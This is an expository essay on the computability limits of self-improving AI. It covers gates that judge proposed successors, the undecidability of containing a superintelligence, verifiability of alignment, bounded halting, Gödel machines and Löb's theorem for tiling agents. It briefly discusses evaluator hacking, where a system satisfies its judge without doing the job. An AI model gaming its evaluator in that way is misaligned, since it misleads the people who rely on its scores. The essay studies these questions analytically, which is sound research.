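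The 1/3 in this result limits the error on each separate proposal. A gate that is right about 99% of proposals and always wrong about the rest does not meet this limit, so the proposition does not rule it out. Coin-tossing does not help with the hard cases, but the proposition does not establish how common those cases are.

Keeping the gate secret helps in a different way, because someone who doesn't know how V works can't write the candidate that defeats it. That candidate still exists, so V is still not both sound and complete, but it may never turn up. Moser and colleagues regard secrecy as an imperfect defence against a particular opponent, because a proposer can learn to predict a gate from its past verdicts.

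They exempt gates that consult people, arguing that such a gate is not a program that always stops. But if human problem-solving is algorithmic, as Ewert believes, then a gate that includes a person is equivalent to some program, and Theorem 1 applies if the person always reaches a verdict. People may still judge improvements better than today's software does, but the theorem is no reason to expect that.

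### What the theorems add to Rice

Moser and colleagues use only classical methods and describe Theorem 1 as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a non-trivial property of what q computes, so no program can decide it.

The paper claims three additions. Its proof produces a specific candidate that the gate gets wrong, the result extends to searching, and a further theorem gives conditions, including limits on running time and the number of proposals, under which guarantees return. The claim about the candidate is weaker than it sounds, because the usual proof of Rice's theorem, through the halting problem, can also be made to yield a program that a supposed decider misjudges. The search theorem follows from Theorem 1 in a few lines. The paper is mainly valuable for stating precisely which guarantees a self-improving system would have to give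 up.

The paper also connects the candidate q with evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy its judge instead of doing the job, but the resemblance is only partial. A system that games its evaluator is bad even though the evaluator accepts it, as q would be if accepted. But q must also be good if the evaluator rejects it, and a system that games its evaluator need not be. Evaluator hacking also doesn't require an undecidable score. For example, a school that teaches only what is in the exam can raise its marks without teaching its pupils much, even though the exam is easy to mark.

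The authors state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings. For example, suppose a gate accepts a change only if it replaces one D(T) detector with another that has a larger T. If detectors are measured by which halting questions they settle, this gate is sound, since a larger T always settles more of them. It is far from complete, because it rejects every other kind of detector, including much better ones. Yet it will approve an endless series of improvements. An incomplete gate misses some opportunities, but a system can keep improving as long as the gate goes on accepting others.

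### Related theorems about safety

Other writers have applied the same mathematics to safety. The best-known example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), argues that no program can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm people. The proof uses a program that runs a given Turing machine on a given input and then carries out a harmful action. Running a Turing machine harms nobody by itself, so this program does harm if and only if the machine halts. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

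To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, can receive any input such a machine could, and has at least one harmful action available. They also require a containment system to block the program whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. This is the demand for soundness and completeness again, with "harmless" in place of "better". A system that blocked their harmful program on every input would protect everyone, but it would not count as a solution because it would also block the program when it would run forever without ever doing harm. The proof rules out perfect protection without any unnecessary blocking.

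Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell when a machine is superintelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox objected that Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a machine computes, and intelligence probably also depends on how it computes. We might hesitate to call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year over each brilliant answer, even though a fast chatbot with the same answers would impress us. Whether a machine leaks a secret can also depend on how it computes, because an observer could read the secret on its tape before the machine erases it, even if the machine never outputs it.

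Fox's argument assumes that speed, or something else about the way a machine works, is part of what we mean by intelligence. If so, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable. Fox recognises that this doesn't make it decidable either. One property that depends on speed is always answering within a time limit that grows with the length of the input. For any program P, we can write a second program that, on an input of length n, runs P for n steps. If P has halted by then, the second program keeps running until it has exceeded the limit. Otherwise, it answers at once. If the limit allows enough time to run those n steps, the second program always stays within it if and only if P never halts. No general method can therefore decide whether programs meet such limits.

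The objection also does not affect the proof about harm, since that proof relies directly on the halting problem. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if it depends only on a machine's outputs, though he would define containment differently.

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a fixed rule that converts each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no program can decide in every case whether a system's safety status will stay the same after the next change. He assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the present program computes, not on how that program is written. He also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and remains so. Under these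 assumptions, keeping the same safety status is a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

From this he draws a much stronger conclusion: even if we know that a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change, and only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule turns every program into one that gives no answer to any input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so if we know that a program is safe now, we can always correctly predict that the next change will make it unsafe. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the present program is safe.

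A system can also keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. Suppose the definition of safety stays the same and every successor, whatever its input, first runs its predecessor on the input 0. If the result is 0, or if no result ever comes, the successor never answers anything. Otherwise it runs its predecessor on the actual input and adds 1 to the answer. This rule satisfies all of Gumbau Mezquita's assumptions. If the first program answers 1 to everything, its successors answer 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, yet it is easy to prove that they are all safe. His theorem establishes that no single method works for all starting programs under such a rule, but it leaves open how well a method could do with a particular system.

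### Writing programs that one can prove correct

All of these theorems concern a judge that must evaluate any program it is given. A builder can instead choose to write only programs whose relevant properties it can prove. Yampolskiy conceded this point, and it is the main objection to using Rice's theorem as a limit on self-improvement.

No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever output a 7. But a programmer can modify any program to change each 7 to an 8 before outputting it. The new program will never output a 7, and the programmer doesn't need to know whether the original would have.

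A similar technique can limit the risk of a self-modification. Suppose a system finds the prime factors of large numbers, and there is a proposed new method that nobody fully understands. The successor could try the new method for one minute and check the result by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime. If the check failed or the minute ran out, it would go back to the old method. Apart from the short time needed for the check, the successor can never be more than a minute slower than its predecessor, and it may be much faster. Proving this requires understanding the old method and the check, but not the new method. The technique only works for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

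People have also proved much larger programs correct. One well-known example is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system, which controls the computer's memory and determines which programs can communicate. It has about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 its developers in Australia completed a proof that the C code always behaves as its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. It took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel.

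That proof covers every input the kernel could receive, which testing could not do. But the developers assumed that the hardware worked, that the assembly code was correct, and that the compiler correctly translated C into machine instructions. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof also does not show whether the programs running on the kernel are good, or whether the specification describes what its users want.

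Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligent machine, they say, would use a language capable of expressing any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since people have proved particular programs correct in C, which is also a general-purpose language. Rice's theorem applies to the set of all programs someone could write in C, but the developers of seL4 only had to prove one program correct, and they had written it with the proof in mind.

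A stronger reason to doubt that a machine can certify every improvement is that many of the abilities we want from AI have no precise specification. A mathematical proof can only show that a program meets a precise specification someone has already written. An operating system kernel can have one because its designers know what it should do in each situation. Nobody has a comparable specification for "better at scientific research" or "harmless to people".

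The builder's advantage comes from knowing why a program works, but training a model adjusts billions of weights without producing an explanation that anyone could turn into a proof. A self-improving system could still use proofs for much of the ordinary software around the model, for instance to show that a faster version of a routine always gives the same results as the old one. For the model itself, the system would have to prove something about weights that it didn't write and may not understand.

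## The claim that the theorem does not reach bounded, fallible systems

On a third view, the theorems about halting and gates do not apply to real AI systems. The theorems concern procedures that answer correctly for every program, and programs with unlimited time and memory. Real AI systems make mistakes, give up on some questions and have limited time and memory. Turing himself made the part of this argument about mistakes.

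### Turing on mistakes

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He also considered an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine that attempts this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually be able to settle any formula.

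Turing replied that this comparison is unfair to the machine. We could let it give occasional wrong answers to the hard formulas instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try out new techniques, and we let them try again. Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought several theorems came close to proving this, but that they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that doesn't claim to be infallible.

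The lecture also contains an early description of self-improvement. Turing imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions. Over time these might change beyond recognition, yet the machine might still produce the results its builders wanted, and much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work. He evidently saw no conflict between this and his theorem, and he did not require the machine to prove that each change was an improvement.

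In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave a longer answer to what he called the mathematical objection. In this objection, an interrogator puts yes-or-no questions to a machine. The interrogator can describe a second machine, closely related to the first, and ask whether the second machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. With a suitable choice of second machine, the first must either answer wrongly or never answer. The objectors infer that machines have a disability that the human intellect lacks.

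Turing replied that nobody has proved that people are free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in a machine's mistake. He added that anyone who catches out a machine this way has beaten only that machine, because another machine may answer the same question correctly. This last reply also applies to self-improvement, because a successor may settle a case that its predecessor could not, as a D(T) detector with a larger T does.

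The 1950 paper also separates two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning comes from a fault, such as a broken part. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine works as its designers intended but prints something false. Turing's example was a machine that generalises from experience, a method we must expect to give wrong results occasionally. He thought machines would soon be able to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. A machine that improves itself by trial in this way can draw the wrong conclusion from a trial.

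According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Martin Davis endorses Turing's reply to the objection, while Penrose rejects it. Penrose holds a Platonist view of mathematics, on which mathematical truths exist independently of us, and he argues that human error is not significant. But their dispute is about whether machines can match the human mind, and a self-improving system only has to do better than its predecessor, not match an infallible mathematician.

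### Limits on a fallible judge

The halting theorem does not rule out a program that always stops but sometimes answers wrongly or says "unknown", though such a program must fail in infinitely many cases. Suppose a program always gave a verdict on halting and was wrong in only finitely many cases. Adding a finite table of the right answers for those cases would produce a program that is always right, even if nobody knew what the table contained. Turing proved that no such program exists, so any program that always gives a verdict must be wrong in infinitely many cases. By the same reasoning, a program that always stops and is never wrong must answer "unknown" in infinitely many cases.

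A gate also cannot keep its probability of error down to 1/3 on every proposal, as Moser and colleagues proved. The same holds for any fixed limit below 1/2, which a gate can achieve by tossing a coin for each proposal. A 1956 result by de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro extends this to machines that could in principle toss coins forever, as long as the probability that they do so is zero.

A developer therefore cannot promise that a gate will be at least 51% reliable no matter what anyone proposes. But Turing's reply requires only good average accuracy on the questions that come up. We trust mathematicians because they are usually right about the questions they work on, and we don't ask them to guarantee an error rate for every possible question.

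### Finite memory

Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Turing noted in 1950 that most actual computers have a finite store, and that computers with an unlimited store are of special interest to theorists. The machine then working at Manchester could store about 165,000 bits, or roughly 20 kilobytes, so it had about 2^165,000 possible states.

The halting problem is decidable for a computer with finite memory, because the computer must eventually stop or repeat an earlier configuration. Suppose it has n bits of memory, counting everything that can change while it runs, and that it receives no further input and does nothing at random. It has 2^n possible configurations, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it must have repeated one and will never stop. A computer with three bits, for example, has eight configurations, so if it has not stopped after eight steps, it never will.

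A judge doesn't have to remember all these configurations. It can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other. If the program is in a loop, the faster copy will eventually reach the same configuration as the slower one. This takes a little more than twice the program's memory. No judge can decide whether every program halts using noticeably less memory than the programs have, because a program could then contain the judge, run it on itself and do the opposite of the verdict.

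The real obstacle is time. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, always chooses the token it scores highest, and bases that choice only on the last million tokens, its context window. Its weights don't change while it writes, so the contents of the window are its whole configuration. There are 100,000^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, possible windows. If the model is still writing after that many further tokens, it will never finish.

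A computer that had checked 10^18 configurations every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35, enough for a context window of seven tokens. If the weights can also change, as in retraining, they become part of the configuration. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possible settings, a number about 480 billion digits long.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in 1967 that arguments based merely on a machine's finiteness may not mean much when the machine has so many possible states.

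However, 2^n is a worst case. Many programs stop or repeat themselves early, and a programmer can often tell what a program will do by reading it. Computer scientists suspect that every method that works for all programs with n bits of memory takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of n, but nobody has proved it.

### Time limits and finite lists of proposals

Developers don't wait for a program to repeat itself. They stop a test after a fixed time and count an unfinished task as a failure. Moser and colleagues show that this restores the guarantees that their earlier theorems ruled out, provided that the list of proposals is also finite. They replace the unlimited score J with a limited one, J_T:

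- J_T(p) = 1 if p, run on the input 0, stops within T steps and outputs 1.
- J_T(p) = 0 in every other case.

J_T is a proxy score, a measurable score that stands in for the performance people want. A program can always compute it by running p for T steps. The searcher in Theorem 3 works with three limits: T steps to test a program, a maximum number of proposals B, and T_E steps for the generator to produce each proposal. It proceeds as follows:

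1. Run p on the input 0 for up to T steps and record its limited score.
2. Run the generator for up to T_E steps to obtain the next proposal. If none appears in that time, skip it.
3. Run the proposal on the input 0 for up to T steps. If its limited score is higher than that of p, return the proposal and stop.
4. After B attempts without success, report that there is no improvement.

The searcher always stops, because it takes finitely many steps and each has a limit. It is sound for the limited score, because it returns a proposal only after measuring a higher score. If the generator delivers all B proposals in time, the searcher also finds an improvement whenever the list contains one, because it tests the proposals in order and either reaches that improvement or returns an earlier one.

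Without the third limit, a generator that got stuck on one proposal would keep the searcher waiting forever. The limits can differ between searches, since the searcher can calculate them from p and the generator before it starts. If T and T_E are both a million and B is 1,000, the searcher has to simulate at most about 2 billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do easily.

The self-referring candidate q from the earlier search theorem, which outputs 0 if the searcher returns it and 1 otherwise, does not defeat this searcher, because this searcher tests q for T steps. To determine whether the searcher returns it, q would have to run the searcher to the end, including those T steps, and it cannot do this within T steps of its own. It therefore outputs nothing in time and scores 0, so the searcher is correct to reject it.

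If q runs for longer, it eventually finds that the searcher rejected it and outputs 1. Under the unlimited score J, q was an improvement that the searcher missed. The guarantee in Theorem 3 covers only J_T.

A cleverer q that tried to predict the verdict quickly, without running the searcher, would also fail, because its prediction would be wrong. If q predicted that the searcher would return it and then output 0, it would score 0, and the searcher would reject it. If q predicted rejection and output 1, it would score 1, and the searcher would return it.

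In an appendix, Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to an agent that makes a fixed number of moves in a simulated world. They assume finitely many possible actions and observations, a cap on the computing time for each move, and probabilities and rewards that are fractions a program can calculate. The score is again decidable, because the searcher can work out the exact average reward by going through every possible course of events. But with ten possible observations after each of 100 moves, there could be 10^100 courses of events, and computing the score exactly would take far too long.

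The condition about fractions avoids another undecidable problem. Suppose rewards could be any real numbers whose digits a program can produce. Two such numbers might agree for a billion digits and differ later, and no program can determine in every case whether they are equal. A cautious gate can also avoid this problem by accepting a change only when the calculation shows a gap larger than a margin fixed in advance.

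### What prediction costs

With a time limit, the halting question becomes whether a program stops within T steps. This problem, called bounded halting, is decidable, because an algorithm can run the program for T steps and check whether it has stopped. A useful algorithm would often need to be faster than that, but in general it can't be much faster.

The proof adapts Turing's argument to a time limit. Suppose a program F can always determine correctly, in only T/2 steps, whether a given program stops within T steps. Let E be a program that runs F to check whether E itself stops within T steps. If F answers "yes", E loops forever, so F is wrong. If F answers "no", E stops at once. E needs only a few steps beyond F's T/2 to obtain its own text and act on the answer, so when T is large it stops within the limit and F is wrong again. Therefore no such F exists. The same proof rules out any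 F that finishes early enough for E to act on its answer within T steps.

Like Turing's theorem, this result applies only to a procedure that must be right about every program. In the worst case, such a procedure must run for roughly as long as the programs it evaluates. But some programs are easy to evaluate without running them. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then stops clearly needs at least a trillion steps.

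Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more general result in 1965, the time hierarchy theorem. Roughly, programs with sufficiently more time can solve yes-or-no problems that no program can solve in less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^3 steps on inputs of length n, but not in about n^2. All of these problems are decidable, so a faster computer helps, but no algorithm, however clever, can solve them in the smaller number of steps.

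Bounded halting, the question of whether a program halts within T steps, is provably intractable if T is written in ordinary digits. The number 10^100 takes only 101 digits to write, but no computer will ever carry out that many steps. The worst-case time for any correct method therefore grows exponentially with the length of the question. For programs with finite memory, computer scientists suspect that no efficient method exists but have not proved it.

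For self-improvement, the halting problem therefore limits what a gate can guarantee with a given computing budget. If a successor may spend an hour on each task, a gate that guarantees a correct verdict on every possible successor needs about an hour of similar computing per task. Testing 1,000 proposals on 1,000 tasks each takes about a million hours, which is expensive but possible for a company that can run many tests at once. If later successors work for a week on each task, the same tests take about 168 million hours. A gate with a fixed budget will eventually be unable to guarantee correct verdicts as successors run for longer.

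This is a much weaker obstacle than undecidability. Moser and colleagues point out that their guarantees hold even if the budgets keep growing, as long as the gate can compute each budget in advance. They also suggest studying gates with more computing power than the system that makes the proposals. A judge can also save a great deal of time if it gives up a guarantee that covers all successors, or if a successor comes with a reason to think it works.

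### Whether learned systems are bounded

Today's large language models use a neural network design called the transformer. To choose one token, a transformer performs a number of multiplications and additions that depends only on the length of its context, not its content, and then stops. The halting question arises only when the model writes token after token, because it might never produce the marker that ends its answer. Developers usually cap the length of an answer, and a model with such a cap is bounded because it always stops.

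Yet researchers have proved that several kinds of neural network are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The proofs require something to grow without limit. If an actual model were Turing complete without that condition, every undecidable question about programs would also be a question about that model.

Proofs for recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, show this most simply. Such a network carries information forward in a list of numbers called its hidden state. One can store a tape in the digits of a number, so that 0110 becomes 0.0110, and then change the tape by arithmetic. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that this construction needs digits in proportion to the amount of tape used. A real network that stores each number in 16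 bits soon runs out of digits.

The first proof that transformers can simulate a Turing machine used numbers of arbitrary precision, according to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025). It also assumed an encoding of each token's position and "hard-max attention", in which the network looks only at the best-matching earlier tokens instead of taking a weighted average over all of them. Proofs of this kind must also let the model write as many intermediate tokens as the simulated computation requires. These tokens, called the chain of thought, serve as the machine's tape. A model that must answer after 1,000 tokens cannot simulate a million steps of a Turing machine at one step per token.

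*Position* (2026) sorts many proofs of Turing completeness by whether they let the context window or the numerical precision grow. Deployed models have fixed precision, but only two of the works it compares assume this. A longer input eventually needs a model with a larger window, so these proofs describe a family of models of increasing size, none of which is Turing complete on its own.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that for any Turing machine there is a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of weights that can simulate it, provided the context window is long enough. Earlier proofs suggested that the window had to grow with the running time of the computation, but in this proof it has to grow only with the memory used. The proof treats the window as a queue, in which new tokens join at one end and old ones leave at the other. The result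 fits the finite-memory argument, because a model with a fixed window has a fixed memory. Whether such a model halts is therefore decidable, but the computation needed is hopelessly large, as already calculated for a window of a million tokens.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that transformers on their own, with finite precision, cannot reproduce some Turing machines, including one for arithmetic, on inputs of unlimited length. Even with infinite precision, a small change to the input affects the output less as the input gets longer. *Constant Bit-size Transformers* also proves its result for finite precision, so the two results can both be right only if they make different assumptions. The claim that transformers are Turing complete therefore means little without stated conditions. A proof that suitable weights exist also does not show that training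 would find them.

The same paper proves that an agent is Turing complete, even with finite precision, if it combines a transformer with modules for making decisions, carrying them out and storing information. A Turing machine is itself a finite table of rules attached to an unlimited tape. A model that can read and write files can serve as the table, with the files as the tape.

A model that can run code can take an even shorter route by writing a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, starting it and waiting for the result. No mathematician can currently say whether that agent would ever move on to its next task. A time limit on the search would ensure that it did, but the model's weights alone do not impose one.

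Any actual storage is finite at every moment, but Turing observed that we can imagine adding more as a computation requires it, and someone who rents storage online can do much the same. Nobody can then state in advance how large the system will become, so there is no fixed n to put into the formula 2^n.

Interaction also weakens the finite-memory argument, which assumed that the computer receives no further input. A chatbot that returns to an earlier configuration may next receive a different message and do something new, so it need not loop. If the chatbot has n bits of memory, a program could still trace the possible moves between its 2^n configurations to determine whether any series of messages would make it stop. But no analysis of the chatbot alone can determine which messages people will send.

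Whether a learned system counts as bounded therefore depends on what someone wants to know about it. An agent with tools, files and an internet connection is bounded for a one-hour test, because the tester stops everything after an hour. Moser and colleagues count today's automated research systems as bounded, since these systems run with limited computing power and consider finitely many candidates. In the one-hour test, a gate can have an exact guarantee about the score within the hour, but not about what the accepted system will do if its users run it for a month.

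## What a system can prove about a stronger successor

A self-improving system might require a proof before each change, because a proof, unlike a time-limited test, can cover every input and any length of time. It is not obvious how much the system would have to know about its successor to produce such a proof. If it had to work out everything the successor would ever do, it would be doing the successor's thinking itself and would have little reason to build the successor.

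### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems limit what such a machine can prove. The initial software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver acts on the world and can be any existing learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the software, including its own code. The machine tries to maximise its utility, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

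The proofs start from axioms, which the machine accepts without proof. These axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the resources that computing uses and whatever the builders know about the environment. With these and the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory, the machine can reason about its own program.

The searcher tests short programs that write proofs. Each program has a probability P, fixed in advance, that determines its share of the running time. In phase i, a program runs for 2^i × P steps, so if P is 1/8, it gets 128 steps in phase 10 and 256 in phase 11. If one of these programs can find a proof, the whole search takes roughly 1/P times as long as that program. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. But if P is one in a billion, the factor is about a billion.

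Before the machine switches to a new program, the searcher must prove a statement of this form, where t is a time in the near future:

*Expected utility if the machine starts the new program at time t > expected utility if it keeps its present software at time t.*

A system that keeps its present software also continues the search. Suppose a new program would earn 100 units of reward, but in another hour the searcher would find one that earns 120, and the delay would reduce the total by 5. Waiting would earn 115, so the statement that switching to the first program is better than keeping the present software is false. A rewrite has to beat everything the searcher might find later, and in this sense Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The new program need not be the best possible one, because a better program might exist that the searcher would never find.

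Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose problem solver begins with a long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. The proof searcher doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of either option, as long as it can prove which is higher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms describe a working lever and the real one is broken, the machine may prove that it should keep pressing the lever. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that agents based on proof must assume prior probabilities for different environments, and that because these are arbitrary, proofs about the environment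 are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He accepted that an agent can prove pure mathematics without observing anything. A proof that a faster routine always returns the same results as the old one is largely mathematical, so the Gödel machine looks more promising for changes to its software than for judgements about the world.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He thinks this should not worry us, because people can't do much without a proof either. But people constantly try out changes and adopt them without proof that they are useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that borrows the name, also relies on tests.

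### Improvements that have no proof

Moser and colleagues treat the Gödel machine as an example of a gate that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof. The gate always stops, because checking a finite proof takes finite time. It is also sound if everything its proof system proves is true, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

A program can list all provable improvements but not all true ones. To list the provable ones, it goes through every possible text in order of length and checks whether each is a valid proof that some program q scores higher than some program p. To see why no program can list all the true ones, suppose the score depends only on whether a program halts and outputs 1. For any program P and input x, let p run P on x and then output 1, and let q output 1 immediately. Since q always halts and outputs 1, it scores higher than p if and only if P never halts on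 x.

A program that could list every true improvement could therefore confirm every case of a program running forever, which no program can do. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the provable ones would complete the list, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

In this example, the unprovable fact is about the present program, p, and there is no doubt that the successor, q, passes. If p visibly fails by outputting 0 and stopping, the gate need not miss anything, because a record of q's run is enough to prove that q passes. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns a gate that receives only the two programs and must find the evidence itself.

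A successor becomes hard to verify when its score depends on every input. Suppose a program passes only if it answers every input. For any program P and input x, let the successor q respond to the number n by running P on x for n steps. If P is still running, q answers, and otherwise q loops forever. So q passes if and only if P never halts on x. No sound proof system can prove that q passes in every case where it does, even if the present program obviously fails.

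### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let S be a system of axioms and rules that has enough arithmetic to reason about programs and whose proofs a program can check. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if S is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem has a short proof in terms of halting.

Let G be a program that searches for a proof in S that G runs forever, and halts if it finds one. Such a program exists by Kleene's theorem. If S proved that G runs forever, G would find the proof and halt. S could then also prove that G halts, by tracing its run, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, G runs forever, but S cannot prove it.

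This argument is elementary enough to carry out in S, so S can prove the statement "if S is consistent, then G runs forever". If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that G runs forever, which we have just ruled out.

The theorem explains why Moser and colleagues require a sound proof system and not just a consistent one. If S is a sound system, adding the false axiom "S is inconsistent" produces a new system that is still consistent, because S cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a program searches S for a contradiction and outputs 1 if it finds one. The new system proves that the program will output 1, so a gate that used this system would accept the program as a replacement for one that outputs 0. But the search will never end, because S contains no contradiction. A consistent system can therefore be wrong when it proves that a program eventually halts.

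A consistent system can't be wrong when it proves that a program runs forever. If the program did halt, the system could prove that too by checking each step of the run, and it would contradict itself.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends Gödel's result from consistency to any statement A. If S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true", then S can already prove A. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

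1. Suppose that S proves "if S proves A, then A is true".
2. Add the axiom "A is false" to S, and call the result S*. In S*, it follows that S does not prove A.
3. If S does not prove A, adding "A is false" to S cannot produce a contradiction, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of A. So S* proves that S* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S* must be inconsistent. The assumption that A is false therefore leads to a contradiction in S, which is a proof of A.

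Anyone who relies on S assumes in practice that whatever it proves is true. But if S could prove this assumption for every statement, it could also prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-improvement in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", whose properties repeat from one successor to the next like a pattern of tiles. Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that this is safe. The natural argument goes like this:

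1. The successor will take an action only after proving in S that the action is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can prove the first step by examining the successor's code. The second step is the general rule that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. For any particular action, S can prove "if S proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if S can prove that the action is safe. The agent could try to prove this implication separately for every action the successor might take, but it would then have to do all of the successor's reasoning in advance.

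This obstacle arises even though the successor's proof system is no stronger than the agent's own. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver notes that the agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the modification was sound. He also explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action, because the agent can check a successor's proof that one action is safe and agree with it, but to delegate, the agent has to affirm in advance every such judgement the successor might make.

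Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not want an agent to need a full understanding of its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes their requirement, the Vingean Principle, that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose actions the first agent cannot predict. The first agent must instead base its trust on more abstract reasoning about the successor's properties.

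If a program changes each 7 to an 8 before outputting it, a system can prove that the program never outputs a 7. The proof does not require predicting the program's other outputs or assuming that the program reasons correctly. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when a successor's actions are safe only if what it proves is true.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system, though the successor may be faster and know more about the world. Level 0 is the system S, and each higher level adds the rule that whatever the level below proves is true. An agent at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9, which can trust one at level 8, and so on. The tenth successor is at level 0 and cannot approve another agent of the same kind.

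Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to continue such a chain forever, with each agent able to justify activating the next. Weaver reports that no agent in these chains falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But an agent still can't prove the consistency of a successor whose system includes everything in its own, because that would also prove its own system consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Weaver also considers restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, but then the protected parts can never improve.

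Another solution is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions about rational agents: they accept the logical consequences of their beliefs, they believe every theorem of their logic, and when they believe something, they believe that they believe it. Together with self-referential sentences, these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem, which makes many standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this, though any such logic has to give up some part of the standard account of a rational agent.

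An agent might also settle for near certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99% confident in its successor's conclusions has not adopted the blanket rule.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a theory of this kind in 2013. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that the probability lies between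 them.

The sentence L, "the system gives L a probability below 1/2", shows how this avoids paradox. If the probability of L were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this, and therefore certain of L, so the probability would be 1. If it were above 1/2, the system would be certain that L is false, so the probability would be 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. The system can be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower margin around 1/2, but it cannot be certain whether the probability is below 1/2. To stay consistent, the system has to be very slightly uncertain about its own beliefs. A larger drawback is that the proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist and gives no way to compute them.

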